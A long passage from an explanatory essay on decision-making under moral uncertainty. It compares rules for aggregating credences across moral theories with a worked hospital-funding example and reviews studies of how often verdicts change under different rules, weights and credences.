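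MacAskill and colleagues would set these credences the way people set other credences in ethics, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. The reasons for adopting a theory can help. If someone stops favouring her family because it seems arbitrary whom she is related to, she has reason to think that strangers matter as much as she used to think her family did. If she instead becomes impartial because impartial theories are simpler, she has more reason to think that her family matters only as much as she used to think strangers did. This advice is sensible, but it does more to narrow the range of scales than to select one.

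### Giving each theory an equal say

If there is no fact about how two theories' scores compare, the agent can rescale them so that each theory has the same influence. Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst options equal on every theory. Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one.

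MacAskill and colleagues reply that equal influence is a principled aim but that Lockhart's method doesn't achieve it. They imagine Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all acts into two classes, right and wrong, and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from forcing ten billion people into lives of agony to saving ten billion lives. Lockhart's method gives both theories the same range, so a single lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as all that agony is on the utilitarian one. Under this method, Sophie mustn't lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

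They propose equalising the theories' variance instead. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. The agent subtracts each theory's mean from its scores, divides by its standard deviation, and averages by credence as before. The argument starts from a flat theory, which scores all options equally and so can't influence any choice. It holds that a theory has more influence the further its scores are from flat, and that theories with equal variance are equally far from flat.

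If the board applies this to its two programmes alone, every theory's scores become +1 for the programme it favours and −1 for the other. The welfare theory's lead of 6 then counts as much as the promise theory's lead of 2. A wins only if the welfare theory has more than half the credence, and A's index is (1/2)², or 1/4.

That figure depends on which options the board includes. Suppose the board adds the option of leaving the money unspent, which scores zero on all three theories and can never win. The standard deviations become about 3.40, 2.49 and 2.45, and A's leads on the three theories become +1.77, −0.80 and −1.22. This raises A's index from 0.25 to about 0.41.

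MacAskill and colleagues compare the methods across all possible decisions, not just the one at hand, which allows some decisions to matter more on one theory than on another. But calculating variance over all possible options requires a measure that sets how much each option counts. The agent avoids choosing an exchange rate between theories, but she needs a distribution over options, which is no easier to justify than a prior over theories.

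### Counting ranks

For theories that only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda rule from voting theory. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, and the agent averages these scores, weighted by its credence in each theory. In the judge's case, the retrial has the highest average. With only two programmes, the Borda scores are again +1 and −1, so A needs more than half the credence to win, and its index is 1/4.

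One argument for Borda is that raising the credence in a theory never makes the outcome worse by that theory's own ranking. MacAskill and colleagues require this of a voting method, and many methods fail, including all those that always choose an option that beats every rival head to head.

In one example, a military commander must choose among four plans for getting aid through enemy territory, and she is uncertain which of five moral views is right. Her credence in the strictest view then rises from 1/16 to 1/4, and her other credences shrink in proportion. One method, which selects the plan whose heaviest head-to-head defeat is the smallest, first recommends arming her soldiers heavily. After the change it recommends bombing an ammunition factory, which is worse according to the view that has become more probable. The Borda winner moves in the right direction, from bombing an enemy hospital,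 the worst plan on the strictest view, to arming the soldiers, the second best.

Borda's main weakness is that the verdict depends on how the agent divides up the options. Suppose the hospital lists a slightly inferior version of A as a third programme. On the welfare theory, A now has two options below it and B has two above it, so A's lead doubles from 2 to 4. On the other two theories, B's lead over A stays at 2. A now wins if the welfare theory has more than a third of the credence, and A's index rises from 1/4 to 4/9. A measure over options can help too, by making near-duplicates share the weight of one option, but someone must then decide what counts as a near-duplicate.

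### Bargaining

Another approach is to imagine a delegate for each theory and have the delegates negotiate. John Nash's bargaining solution selects the agreement with the largest product of gains, where each delegate's gain is how much better it does than if talks failed. To account for credences, each gain is raised to the power of the credence in that delegate's theory before the gains are multiplied.

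Suppose the delegates can divide the hospital's money, giving a share x to A and the rest to B, and that benefits are proportional to funding. If talks fail, each delegate gets the worse of the two programmes on her own theory. The delegates then maximise

(6x)^c1 × (2(1 − x))^c2 × (3(1 − x))^c3

The numbers 6, 2 and 3 only multiply the whole expression by a constant, so they don't affect which x is best. The remaining factor, x^c1 × (1 − x)^(1 − c1), is largest when x equals c1, so A's share of the money equals the credence in the welfare theory. Each percentage point of credence moves one per cent of the budget, and rescaling a theory doesn't change the split. A gets the larger share in a quarter of the lists.

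If the hospital can't divide the money, x can be A's chance in a lottery, but then the hospital would be choosing by random draw. Without a division or a lottery, the programmes tie under the rule, because each leaves at least one delegate with no gain, which makes both products zero.

The main objection is that the result depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose programme B goes ahead unless everyone agrees otherwise. Any money for A would make the delegates of the promise and priority theories worse off, so they refuse, and B gets everything even if the welfare theory has 90% of the credence. One reply is that if talks fail, a delegate chosen by lot should decide, with each delegate's chance equal to the credence in their theory. In this example that again gives A a chance of c1, but it is hard to say why this fallback, rather than another, should apply to imaginary negotiations.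 In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt find bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than averaging but tentatively prefer averaging overall.

### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) assume a common scale and replace the ordinary average with one less sensitive to outliers. To compute their k-trimmed mean, the agent sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest, drops whole theories from each end as long as the credence dropped at that end is no more than k, and averages the rest. She should also divide by the remaining credence, a step their definition omits but their worked example includes. Their other rule, the highest median, gives each option its middle score, with at most half the credence on higher scores and at most half on lower ones.

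They illustrate the problem with a firefighting robot that has time for only one room. The right-hand room contains a collapsed person, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. On a utilitarian theory with a credence of 0.99, going left scores −1 and going right scores −2. On a deontological theory with a credence of 0.01, going left scores −10,000 and going right scores −1,000. The credence-weighted average is −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. By the break-even formula, it would go right for any credence in the deontological theory above 1 in 9,001. Under the median rule, or with k at 0.1, it goes left.

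Szabo and colleagues also give what they describe as the first formal definition of fanaticism. A group of theories is dominant if the overall ranking of the options matches the ranking from that group alone and differs from the ranking the remaining theories would give. A rule is k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options one starts with, one can add a group of theories that is dominant despite having a total credence of at most k. They call a rule Pascalian if this holds for every k between 0 and 0.5, however small.

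Averaging is provably fanatical. So is maximin, which ignores credence and picks the option with the best worst score. A k-trimmed mean is fanatical for credences above k but not for credences up to k, and the highest median isn't fanatical at all. The proof for averaging adds a theory whose scores for the options differ by enough to swamp the other theories. It shows that swamping is always possible, not that any theory people take seriously has stakes that large.

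In the hospital case, suppose N is 600, k is 0.1, and the promise and priority theories equally split the credence that the welfare theory doesn't have. If the welfare theory has 9% of the credence, the trimming rule drops it and B wins by 2.5 points. If it has 11%, the rule keeps it and A wins by about 64. Trimming raises the break-even credence from about 0.4% to 10%, but it also makes the strength of the recommendation jump at an arbitrary point.

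The median goes further, because once a theory has more than half the credence, the others have no influence, however high their stakes. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a serious drawback. They expect a moderate amount of trimming to work best but don't say how much.

### Changing the scores instead of the rule

Averaging can also fail to produce an answer when the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by lying and has 1% credence in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. If lying scores minus infinity on that theory, averaging implies that he mustn't lie. But he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then he can't calculate a meaningful average for either option.

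Their main reply is that infinite payoffs cause the same trouble under ordinary uncertainty, so whatever solves the problem there should solve it here. They also suggest giving each option a two-part score, whose second part matters only when the first parts tie. The ban on lying affects the first part. Saving lives affects only the second part on one version of utilitarianism, but affects the first on another. Doug should lie if his credence in the latter version is at least 1/99 of his credence in the ban. This is the intuitively right answer, but it oddly depends on a credence of 1% in the ban and about 0.01% in that version of utilitarianism, while the remaining 99% can only break ties.

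Makins thinks swamping arises because averaging takes its scores directly from the theories, whereas decision theory normally uses the agent's own preferences. He proposes scoring options by the agent's desires, supposing each theory true in turn. This can prevent swamping because those desires needn't be as extreme as the theories' scores.

He gives the example of a lottery winner deciding between a malaria charity and her family. On an impartial theory, in which she has a credence of 0.4, the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. On a family-centred theory, in which she has a credence of 0.6, they score 40 and 60. Averaging the scores favours the charity by 424 to 40, and would favour it for any credence in the impartial theory above about 2%. Suppose instead that her desires are weighted by her credences. If she were convinced of the impartial theory, her desire to give to the charity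 would exceed her desire to give to her family by only 25. If she were convinced of the family-centred theory, her desires would match its scores. The break-even credence is then 20/45, or about 44%. Her credence of 0.4 is below that, so she should give the money to her family.

One objection comes from philosophers who hold that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If supposing a theory true means being moved as strongly as its stakes require, high-stakes theories again swamp the others. Makins replies that moral judgements may always provide some motivation without overriding everything else. He adds that anyone who thinks they do override everything else has little reason to complain when a high-stakes theory determines the verdict.

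Makins's proposal stops swamping from affecting everyone who has a little credence in a high-stakes theory, but it does so by allowing people to care less about morality than the theories require. He accepts that they may be open to moral criticism for this. Two people with the same credences could also reach opposite verdicts because their desires differ, and a hospital board would have to decide whose desires count.

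### When insensitivity to credence is a virtue

For the original hospital scores, the rules compare as follows when every list of credences is equally likely:

| Rule | When A wins | Equal credences | A's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | c1 above (2 + c3)/8 | A | 1/2 |
| My Favourite Theory | c1 is the largest | Tie | 1/3 |
| Equal variance over the two programmes | c1 above 1/2 | B | 1/4 |
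| Borda | c1 above 1/2 | B | 1/4 |
| Nash bargaining over the money | A's share is c1 | A gets a third | 1/4 (larger share) |
| Highest median | c1 above 1/2 | B | 1/4 |
| Maximin | Always | A | 1 |

The four figures of 1/4 coincide because there are only two programmes. With more options, these rules can disagree.

Maximin is the least sensitive to credence and the hardest to defend. A's worst score is 3 and B's is 2, so A wins even if the board is 99% sure of the priority theory. The verdict is stable only because maximin doesn't take into account the evidence about which theory is true. An arbitrary choice of zero point can also reverse it. Adding ten points to both programmes' scores on the welfare theory leaves the difference between them unchanged but makes B win for every list.

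Insensitivity to credence can be easier to justify under averaging, depending on why the stakes are large. Suppose A's lead on the welfare theory is 600 because the programme helps a hundred times as many patients as the board thought. If the board had already accepted the exchange rate between welfare points and promise points before it learned this, it has good reason to run A even at a low credence in the welfare theory, just as people wear seatbelts although they don't expect to crash. But if the lead is 600 only because someone chose a different exchange rate, the board has no such reason. It should repeat the calculation with other rates it finds equally defensible. If the verdict changes, it depends on the choice of rate, even if it seems robust to changes in credence.

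Whether fanaticism is objectionable also depends on what the credences represent. Szabo and colleagues object to it partly on democratic grounds, because in their robot example a credence is the share of stakeholders who support a theory. It is reasonable to object when 1% of a population dictates what happens to everyone. For one person in doubt, however, 1% is the probability of doing something terrible, and she may reasonably give something up to avoid it. Szabo and colleagues apply their results to individuals as well, but the democratic argument doesn't apply to that case. A rule that ignores small credences may therefore suit a public body dividing influence among stakeholders but be reckless for an individual.

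In the hospital's case, the board can't rely on robustness of either kind. At equal credences, A wins under averaging but loses under Borda, equal variance and the median. Halving one theory's scores also reverses the result under averaging. So the board has to defend its credences, its exchange rate and its choice of rule before it runs A.

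## What studies have found about how often verdicts change

Several groups have modelled moral decisions with more theories and options than the hospital case, and have varied the scores, the rule or the credences. Their models show what changes the verdict in particular cases, but do not give a general rate at which verdicts change. Analysts who rank drugs and countries have varied the weights in far more comparisons, and their results help explain why some verdicts change much more easily than others.

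### A parliament for donors

The research organisation Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool for donors who are unsure which moral views should guide their giving. Each worldview in the tool combines a moral theory with an attitude to risk. It also gives weights from 0 to 1 to considerations such as which creatures benefit, whether they are alive now or will exist later, and whether a project adds something good or prevents something bad. The Kantian worldview, for example, gives humans full weight and other animals none.

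The tool also contains 19 hypothetical projects. Each has a scale, which is the value it would create if it succeeded and one cared fully about everything it did. Each also has figures for who benefits and for the chances of failing or backfiring. The tool uses these to calculate each project's score under each worldview. Users then give each worldview delegates in proportion to their credence in it, and choose a rule for dividing the money.

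One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats in order to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than a thousand times that of a tuberculosis project, yet no worldview ranks it first. In a parliament that represents all worldviews equally, it does badly under expected choiceworthiness, Nash bargaining and approval voting. (Under approval voting, delegates approve every allocation above some threshold of value, and the one with the most approvals wins.) When Rethink Priorities made the fund's scale ten times larger, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still did not.

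The change makes no difference on some worldviews. Person-affecting consequentialism, for example, counts only people who already exist, so a more valuable future adds nothing to the fund's score. Under averaging, very high scores on other worldviews can make up for this, but approval voting depends on how many worldviews find an allocation good enough. The result for Nash bargaining is consistent with that rule ignoring the units in which a theory keeps its scores. Multiplying one project's scale improves that project relative to the others on every worldview that values what it does, which a change of units doesn't do.

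The credences stayed equal throughout this test, so it measures sensitivity to the facts about a project rather than to moral views. Rethink Priorities conclude that key factual uncertainties matter at least as much as moral ones for the worldviews popular among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their resources. Even an arts project comes first on almost every worldview if its scale is large enough. But the effect of a tenfold change also depends on the starting point, and Rethink Priorities chose the default scales to make the worldviews' rankings look intuitively right.

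Rethink Priorities also built a parliament to represent the effective altruism community. In a 2019 survey of the community, about 67% identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other forms of consequentialism, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology. Two thirds of the parliament's delegates were utilitarians of various kinds, a quarter of them negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering but not about adding pleasure. The parliament then divided a budget between nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes.

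| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and a project on risks from AI |
| Ranked choice voting | Shrimp welfare alone |
| Approval voting | All three areas, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining | The widest spread |

Another rule lets each worldview spend its own share of the budget, and it produces almost the same spread as Nash bargaining. Some of this spread comes from assuming that extra money does less good the more a project already has, but Rethink Priorities reports the same general pattern without that assumption.

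Changing the rule while keeping the delegates fixed was enough to move most of the budget. The test doesn't show how far a different set of delegates would have moved it. The survey measured how many people hold each view, not how confident they are in it. It also covered broad families of theories, so Rethink Priorities had to decide how many delegates to give each worldview within a family.

### Healthcare budgets

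In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues apply a version of the tool to three health budgets. They use six worldviews: a Social Engineer who wants to transform healthcare for future societies, a Rule of Rescue view that puts people in immediate danger first, a Capabilities view, a Utilitarian, a Libertarian and a view that aims to redress past inequalities. They assign every project the same scale, so any disagreement between the worldviews is about values. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it removes the factor that dominated the Cassandra test.

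In the first case, a local government has a COVID-19 grant to spend on air filters in schools, enforcement of mask rules, antiviral drugs for hospitals, research on a better vaccine, or outreach to get more people vaccinated with the existing one. With one delegate per worldview, expected choiceworthiness allocates all the money to vaccine research, because the Social Engineer and the Utilitarian favour it so strongly. The Borda rule selects outreach, which every worldview ranks fairly high. Maximin divides the money almost evenly, and bargaining allocates some to every option except mask enforcement.

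Clatterbuck and colleagues then added more Social Engineers and Utilitarians, and nearly every rule switched to vaccine research. Bargaining shifted less than the other rules because minority worldviews still controlled part of the budget. They don't report how large the change has to be, but their tables of scores contain enough information to calculate it. Multiplying a project's scores across their six moral dimensions reproduces the choices reported above for averaging and Borda, but adding them doesn't.

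| Worldview | Research minus outreach |
|---|---|
| Social Engineer | +0.330 |
| Utilitarian | +0.074 |
| Capabilities | −0.001 |
| Redress past inequalities | −0.048 |
| Rule of Rescue | −0.057 |
| Libertarian | −0.167 |

Four of the six worldviews prefer outreach, but with equal credences research leads by 0.022 because the Social Engineer strongly prefers it. The hospital's programme A won in the same way. Outreach overtakes research once the Libertarian's credence rises from 17% to more than about 26%, with the other five worldviews sharing the rest equally. If all ways of dividing credence among the six are equally likely, research beats outreach in about 61% of them. The verdict between the two leading projects is therefore not much more secure than the hospital's.

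Some reversals matter little. In the second case, a government wants to improve maternal health, and its five options include two pairs of projects with very similar scores. One pair is campaigning against child marriage and keeping girls in school, and the other is emergency obstetric units and trained attendants in rural clinics. Unless returns diminish, a government that uses bargaining or averaging will tend to fund only the slightly better project in each pair. A small shift in credence could then move a whole budget from one project to another that scores almost the same.

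### Trolley problems at every credence

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, train software agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error which actions earn high scores. The agents face versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. A runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent stands on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only people harmed by the agent's own intervention. Ecoffet and Lehman vary X and the credence in each theory, and map which act the agent chooses.

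They compare two rules. One is Nash voting, which is different from Nash bargaining. It gives each theory a limited number of votes, scaled by its credence, to cast for or against the available acts. In the basic problem, each theory uses all its votes to support the act it prefers, even if the preference is slight. The theory with more credence therefore always wins, whether X is 2 or far larger, and the map has a single boundary at a credence of one half.

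The agents became somewhat sensitive to stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems and the number of people in the second was unknown during the first. A theory with little at stake in the first problem could then gain by saving votes for the second. But the boundary between the agents' choices was irregular because training under Nash voting was unstable.

The other rule, variance voting, is the equal-variance method applied to a series of decisions. Over the hospital's two programmes alone, that method removed the stakes altogether. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by averaging each theory's variance over all the situations the agent meets, so a case with an unusually large X counts for more than a typical one. If each episode contains one decision, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is above

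R/(R + X − 1)

where R is the typical size of X − 1 (strictly, the square root of the average of its square). If R is 5, utilitarianism needs 83% of the credence when two people are on the track, 50% when there are six, and 33% when there are eleven.

In a second version, the agent can also stop the trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, and diverting it now harms two people. The utilitarian theory ranks pushing highest and the deontological theory ranks doing nothing highest, so diverting is a compromise. Nash voting almost never selects diverting, because it favours the top-ranked act of whichever theory has more credence. Variance voting selects it over a wide range of credences. With ten people on the track, and the variance taken over the three acts in that case alone, diverting wins for any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. The compromise makes the verdict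 less sensitive to credence, because a board whose credence in utilitarianism moves from 40% to 60% no longer changes its verdict.

A third version adds an act that sets off a "doomsday" and harms a great many people. Both theories rank it last and the agent never chooses it, so adding it doesn't affect Nash voting, but it does move the boundary under variance voting. The act scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, so it increases the spread of the utilitarian scores more and weakens that theory's vote on the other acts. With ten people on the track and the variance again taken over that case alone, the credence required for utilitarianism to prevail rises from 50% to about 77%.

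These maps come closer than the parliament results to measuring how verdicts depend on credences. They still don't give a rate, and calculating one from a map's area would be arbitrary because the result depends on the range of X plotted. Under variance voting, a map drawn for X up to 100 would show diverting far more often than one drawn for X up to 10. The maps also cover only two theories, whose scores are as artificial as those in the hospital example. The training method may be more useful than the maps. Ecoffet and Lehman train their agents on a wide variety of credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining and can test a whole range of them with little extra computation.

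Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, train three language models on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, then combine their outputs by expected choiceworthiness. They give the three theories equal credence, citing a survey of philosophers in which the theories had 32%, 31% and 37% support. They never vary these credences.

Varying the credences slightly would have changed almost nothing in the part of Takeshita and colleagues' evaluation that showed philosophy students pairs of acts. They divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation over the two acts. This makes every theory's lead the same size, so the act favored by two of the three theories wins unless the third theory has more than half the credence. The survey's exact shares give the same verdict as equal credences, unless a theory is indifferent between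 the two acts. The test material also contained no real moral dilemmas, where one would expect the theories to disagree most.

### Weights in a drug comparison

Regulators comparing drugs must weigh benefits against side effects, which is a problem of goal weights rather than credences. *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from IMI PROTECT, a European project on assessing medicines, compares rimonabant, sibutramine, orlistat and a placebo for weight loss on five criteria: achieving a 10% weight loss, a change in HDL cholesterol, and psychiatric, cardiovascular and gastrointestinal disorders. The team ran 100,000 simulations under each of four assumptions about the weights.

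| What the analysts assume about the weights | Share of runs in which sibutramine comes first |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each weight can be anything from 0 to 1 | 74% |
| A range for each weight | 82% |
| An order of importance | 82% |
| Exact weights obtained from stakeholders | 83% |

Sibutramine came first in 74% of runs when nothing was known about the weights, only nine percentage points less than when they were known exactly. Even with fixed weights, it failed to come first in 17% of runs because the simulations also varied the clinical data within their margins of error. Most of the doubt about its ranking therefore came from the clinical data, and the 74% share doesn't mean that 26% of possible weights favour another drug.

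Some of the four assumptions contradict each other. Stakeholders gave gastrointestinal disorders a weight of 0.6, the second highest, whereas the range for that criterion stopped at 0.4 and the order of importance put it last. The results still hardly differ, which is stronger evidence of robustness than if the assumptions had agreed, though only for these four options. IMI PROTECT warns that the choice of weights may matter more in other cases.

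### Country rankings

Economists have tested much larger sets of comparisons. The Human Development Index, in the version used until 2010, is the equally weighted average of a country's scores for health, education and income. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) examine how many of its pairwise rankings would stay the same under any choice of weights. A ranking stays the same exactly when the higher country scores at least as well on all three criteria. In the 2004 data for 177 countries, this holds for 10,875 of the 15,576 possible pairs (69.8%), but for only 4 of the 45 pairs among the ten highest countries.

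Even a small lead can be impossible to reverse by changing the weights. Australia leads Sweden by only 0.006, but it is ahead on every criterion, so it stays ahead under any weights. Ireland leads Canada by the same margin, but it is ahead on education and income and behind on health. Moving a tenth of the total weight to health, taken equally from the other two criteria, puts Canada ahead.

Foster and colleagues measure cases in between by dividing a country's lead at the official weights by the sum of that lead and its rival's largest lead on any one criterion. For Ireland and Canada, this ratio is 0.006/(0.006 + 0.037), or 0.14. In a revised version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) show that the ratio is the largest share of contamination at which a ranking still holds, with contamination defined as in the hospital test. The hospital's figure at equal credences was 0.1,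 so its verdict is more fragile than Ireland's lead over Canada. The ratio is at least 0.25 for about 92% of all pairs of countries, but for only 20 of the 45 pairs in the top ten.

The measure also applies to credences under the averaging rule, but the 70% figure doesn't carry over, because it depends on how closely health, education and income are correlated.

Other indices give very different figures. The last column below shows the share expected if the criteria were unrelated. In that case, whichever country leads on the first criterion has an even chance of leading on each of the others, so the share with D criteria is (1/2)^(D − 1).

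| Index | Criteria | Pairs that hold under all weights | Expected if criteria were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% | 25% |
| Environmental Performance Index, two categories | 2 | 47.4% | 50% |
| Environmental Performance Index, six categories | 6 | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Environmental Performance Index, ten categories | 10 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% | 0.2% |

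The three versions of the Environmental Performance Index give every country the same overall score at their official weights and differ only in how finely they divide the criteria. As the division gets finer, the share of fully robust pairs falls from almost half to less than one in sixty, because with more categories it is easier to find one that favours the lower country and put all the weight on it. Dividing a moral theory into variants that disagree about some options has the same effect, since all the credence can then go to a single variant. Whether a verdict holds "whatever the credences" therefore depends on which theories are listed, and adding theories can make such verdicts rarer but never more common.

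### Agreement between criteria

The number of criteria explains only part of the pattern. The Human Development Index has one more criterion than the simplest environmental index but a much higher share of robust pairs, because countries with good health also tend to have good education and high incomes. By contrast, the two environmental categories, environmental health and ecosystem vitality, rank pairs of countries in opposite orders slightly more often than in the same order.

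In *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth connect the share of robust pairs to this kind of association, including Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two criteria order the same way minus the share they order differently. With two criteria and no ties, the robust pairs are exactly those that both criteria order the same way, so tau for the two environmental categories is 0.474 − 0.526, or about −0.05.

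The effect of agreement can also be calculated for weights drawn at random. Suppose there are three criteria, each with a variance of one across the options, and every two of them have the same correlation r. Draw two lists of weights, w and v, independently and evenly from the simplex, and score all the options with each. The covariance between the two sets of totals is

(1 − r) × Σ wi × vi + r

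Each weight averages 1/3, so the sum averages 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, and the covariance averages (1 + 2r)/3. The variance of the totals under one list has the same form, with wi² in place of wi × vi. The average of wi² under an even spread is 1/6, so that sum averages 1/2 and the variance averages (1 + r)/2. Dividing the average covariance by the average variance gives a rough figure for how well two random weightings agree:

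2(1 + 2r) / (3(1 + r))

We can turn this into a rate of reversals by assuming that the totals follow a bell curve. Two weightings with a correlation of ρ then put a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of pairs of options in opposite orders.

| Correlation between criteria (r) | Correlation between two random weightings | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 27% |
| −0.4 | 0.22 | 43% |

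When the correlation between criteria is 0.5, someone who drew weights at random would usually rank two options the same way as someone who used different weights. At −0.4, the ranking from one set of random weights is little help in predicting the ranking from another, given that unrelated rankings would differ on 50% of pairs. Three criteria can't all have correlations below −0.5 with one another, and at that limit the formula gives zero.

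These figures also depend on the distribution. If the draws come from a Dirichlet distribution with alpha = 10, the average sum of squared weights falls from 1/2 to 11/31, and the figure for r = −0.4 rises from 0.22 to 0.69.

### Which cases a study counts

Estimating how often moral verdicts change requires knowing how strongly moral theories agree about the options people actually face, which the studies described above don't measure. Ecoffet and Lehman chose the trolley problem because it separates utilitarianism from deontology, and Rethink Priorities designed its projects to highlight differences between worldviews. Such cases are useful for comparing rules, but they guarantee conflict between theories. Most everyday choices probably produce much less conflict, since few moral theories disagree about whether to return a lost wallet.

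Selection can also happen unintentionally. The top ten countries in the Human Development Index have similar totals, so a country that leads on one criterion is often behind on another. The same is true of options on a shortlist, because people discard those that are worse in every respect before they deliberate seriously, leaving options on which the criteria conflict. Reversals may therefore be much more common among the options a board discusses than among all the options it could have considered.

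The kind of comparison also matters. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) find that more than two thirds of the improvements countries made on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the alternative weights they selected. By contrast, rankings between countries on the same index are mostly robust. The two studies used different sets of weights, though, so the kind of comparison may not explain the whole difference.

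Suppose the hospital's board faces a hundred choices. Its three theories favour the same option in ninety of them, and the other ten have the same scores as the choice between programmes A and B. If the board draws two lists of credences independently and evenly, the two verdicts will always match on the ninety. On each of the other ten, they will differ half the time, because each option is best under half the possible lists. The board could truthfully report that random credences change 5% of its verdicts, or 50% of its difficult ones.

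## Ways to set credences over moral theories from evidence

A board that draws its credences at random does no better than a coin toss on the ten choices where its theories conflict. To do better, it needs credences based on evidence about which theory is correct. That evidence could come from the views of its members, philosophers or the public, or from its reactions to particular cases, but the board would need further assumptions to turn any of these into credences.

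### Asking the board members

Each member can start by using imaginary bets to estimate her confidence in each theory, since nobody could settle real ones. Suppose an infallible judge is about to reveal which theory is correct. The member can bet on the welfare theory or on drawing a red ball from an urn, for the same prize. If she prefers to bet on the urn when 40 of its 100 balls are red, but on the welfare theory when only 20 are, her credence in that theory is between 0.2 and 0.4, and further questions can narrow the range. She repeats this for the other theories and rescales the three numbers to sum to one.

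Few people could answer such questions precisely enough for the hospital's purposes. If a member reports credences of 30%, 35% and 35% in the welfare, promise and priority theories, programme A is ahead by 0.05. But if she rounded those figures to the nearest five points and her real credences are 28%, 35% and 37%, programme B is ahead by 0.13.

Wanting a particular answer may also bias members' credences. Alice, who is choosing between a restaurant meal and bed nets, has a motive to doubt her obligations to strangers. Similarly, a member who likes programme A and knows that it needs a credence of about 0.29 in the welfare theory may convince herself that hers is 0.30. Writing down credences before seeing the scores would guard against this.

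### From a ranking to numbers

A member who can't give numbers may still be able to rank the theories from most to least probable. The lists of credences that respect her ranking form a small triangle, one sixth of the whole. At one corner the top theory has all the credence, at another the top two have half each, and at the third all three are equal. If every list in the small triangle is equally likely, the average list is the average of the corners:

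- top theory: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18
- middle theory: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18
- bottom theory: (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 2/18

These are rank-order centroid weights, named after the triangle's centre of mass. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) gives the general formula, in which the theory ranked k out of n gets (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)/n. With six theories, the top one gets about 41% and the bottom one about 3%.

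Under expected choiceworthiness, only the average of a distribution over credences affects the verdict. A board that knows nothing but the ranking, and treats all the lists that fit it as equally likely, should therefore act on exactly these numbers. If it ranks the promise theory first, the welfare theory second and the priority theory last, A's lead is

6 × 5/18 − 2 × 11/18 − 3 × 2/18 = 1/9

so A wins even though the most probable theory favours B. If the board ranks the priority theory first, the welfare theory second and the promise theory last, B wins by 7/18. Neither ranking settles the matter by itself. A wins on 4/7 of the lists that fit the first ranking and on 2/5 of those that fit the second.

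Other formulas turn ranks into numbers too. For three theories, rank sum weights are proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and rank reciprocal weights to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The sum reciprocal formula divides the rank sum numbers by three and adds them to the rank reciprocal numbers. A member might also have rated each theory's plausibility separately from 0 to 1, then rescaled the ratings to sum to 1. If all ratings that fit the member's ranking are equally likely, the average of the rescaled lists is less extreme than the centroid.

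| Method | Credences from top to bottom | A's lead: promise, welfare, priority | A's lead: priority, welfare, promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | +0.11 | −0.39 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52, 0.30, 0.17 | +0.26 | −0.09 |
| Separate ratings, rescaled | 0.52, 0.32, 0.15 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Rank sum | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | +0.50 | +0.17 |

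For the second ranking, the choice of method decides which programme wins.

Decision analysts have tested such formulas on goal weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found that centroid weights identified the best option more accurately than the other rank-based formulas it evaluated. But *A note on using centroid weights in additive multi-criteria decision analysis* shows that which formula performs best in these tests depends entirely on how the testers define the space from which they draw the "true" weights. *Weight approximations in multi-attribute decision models* recommends centroid weights where people divide a fixed total among the goals, but not where they rate each goal separately and rescale the ratings. *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods* mentions another complaint, that centroid weights put too much emphasis on the top rank. *An Empirical Comparison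 of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with weights elicited in real decisions and found that the sum reciprocal formula came closest on average.

Credences must sum to one, so they are more like shares of a total than separate ratings. This favours the centroid, but only if the uniform distribution describes the board's uncertainty well. A symmetric Dirichlet distribution with a very small alpha would give the top-ranked theory nearly all the credence, and one with a very large alpha would give each of the three theories nearly a third, whatever the ranking.

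### Counting philosophers

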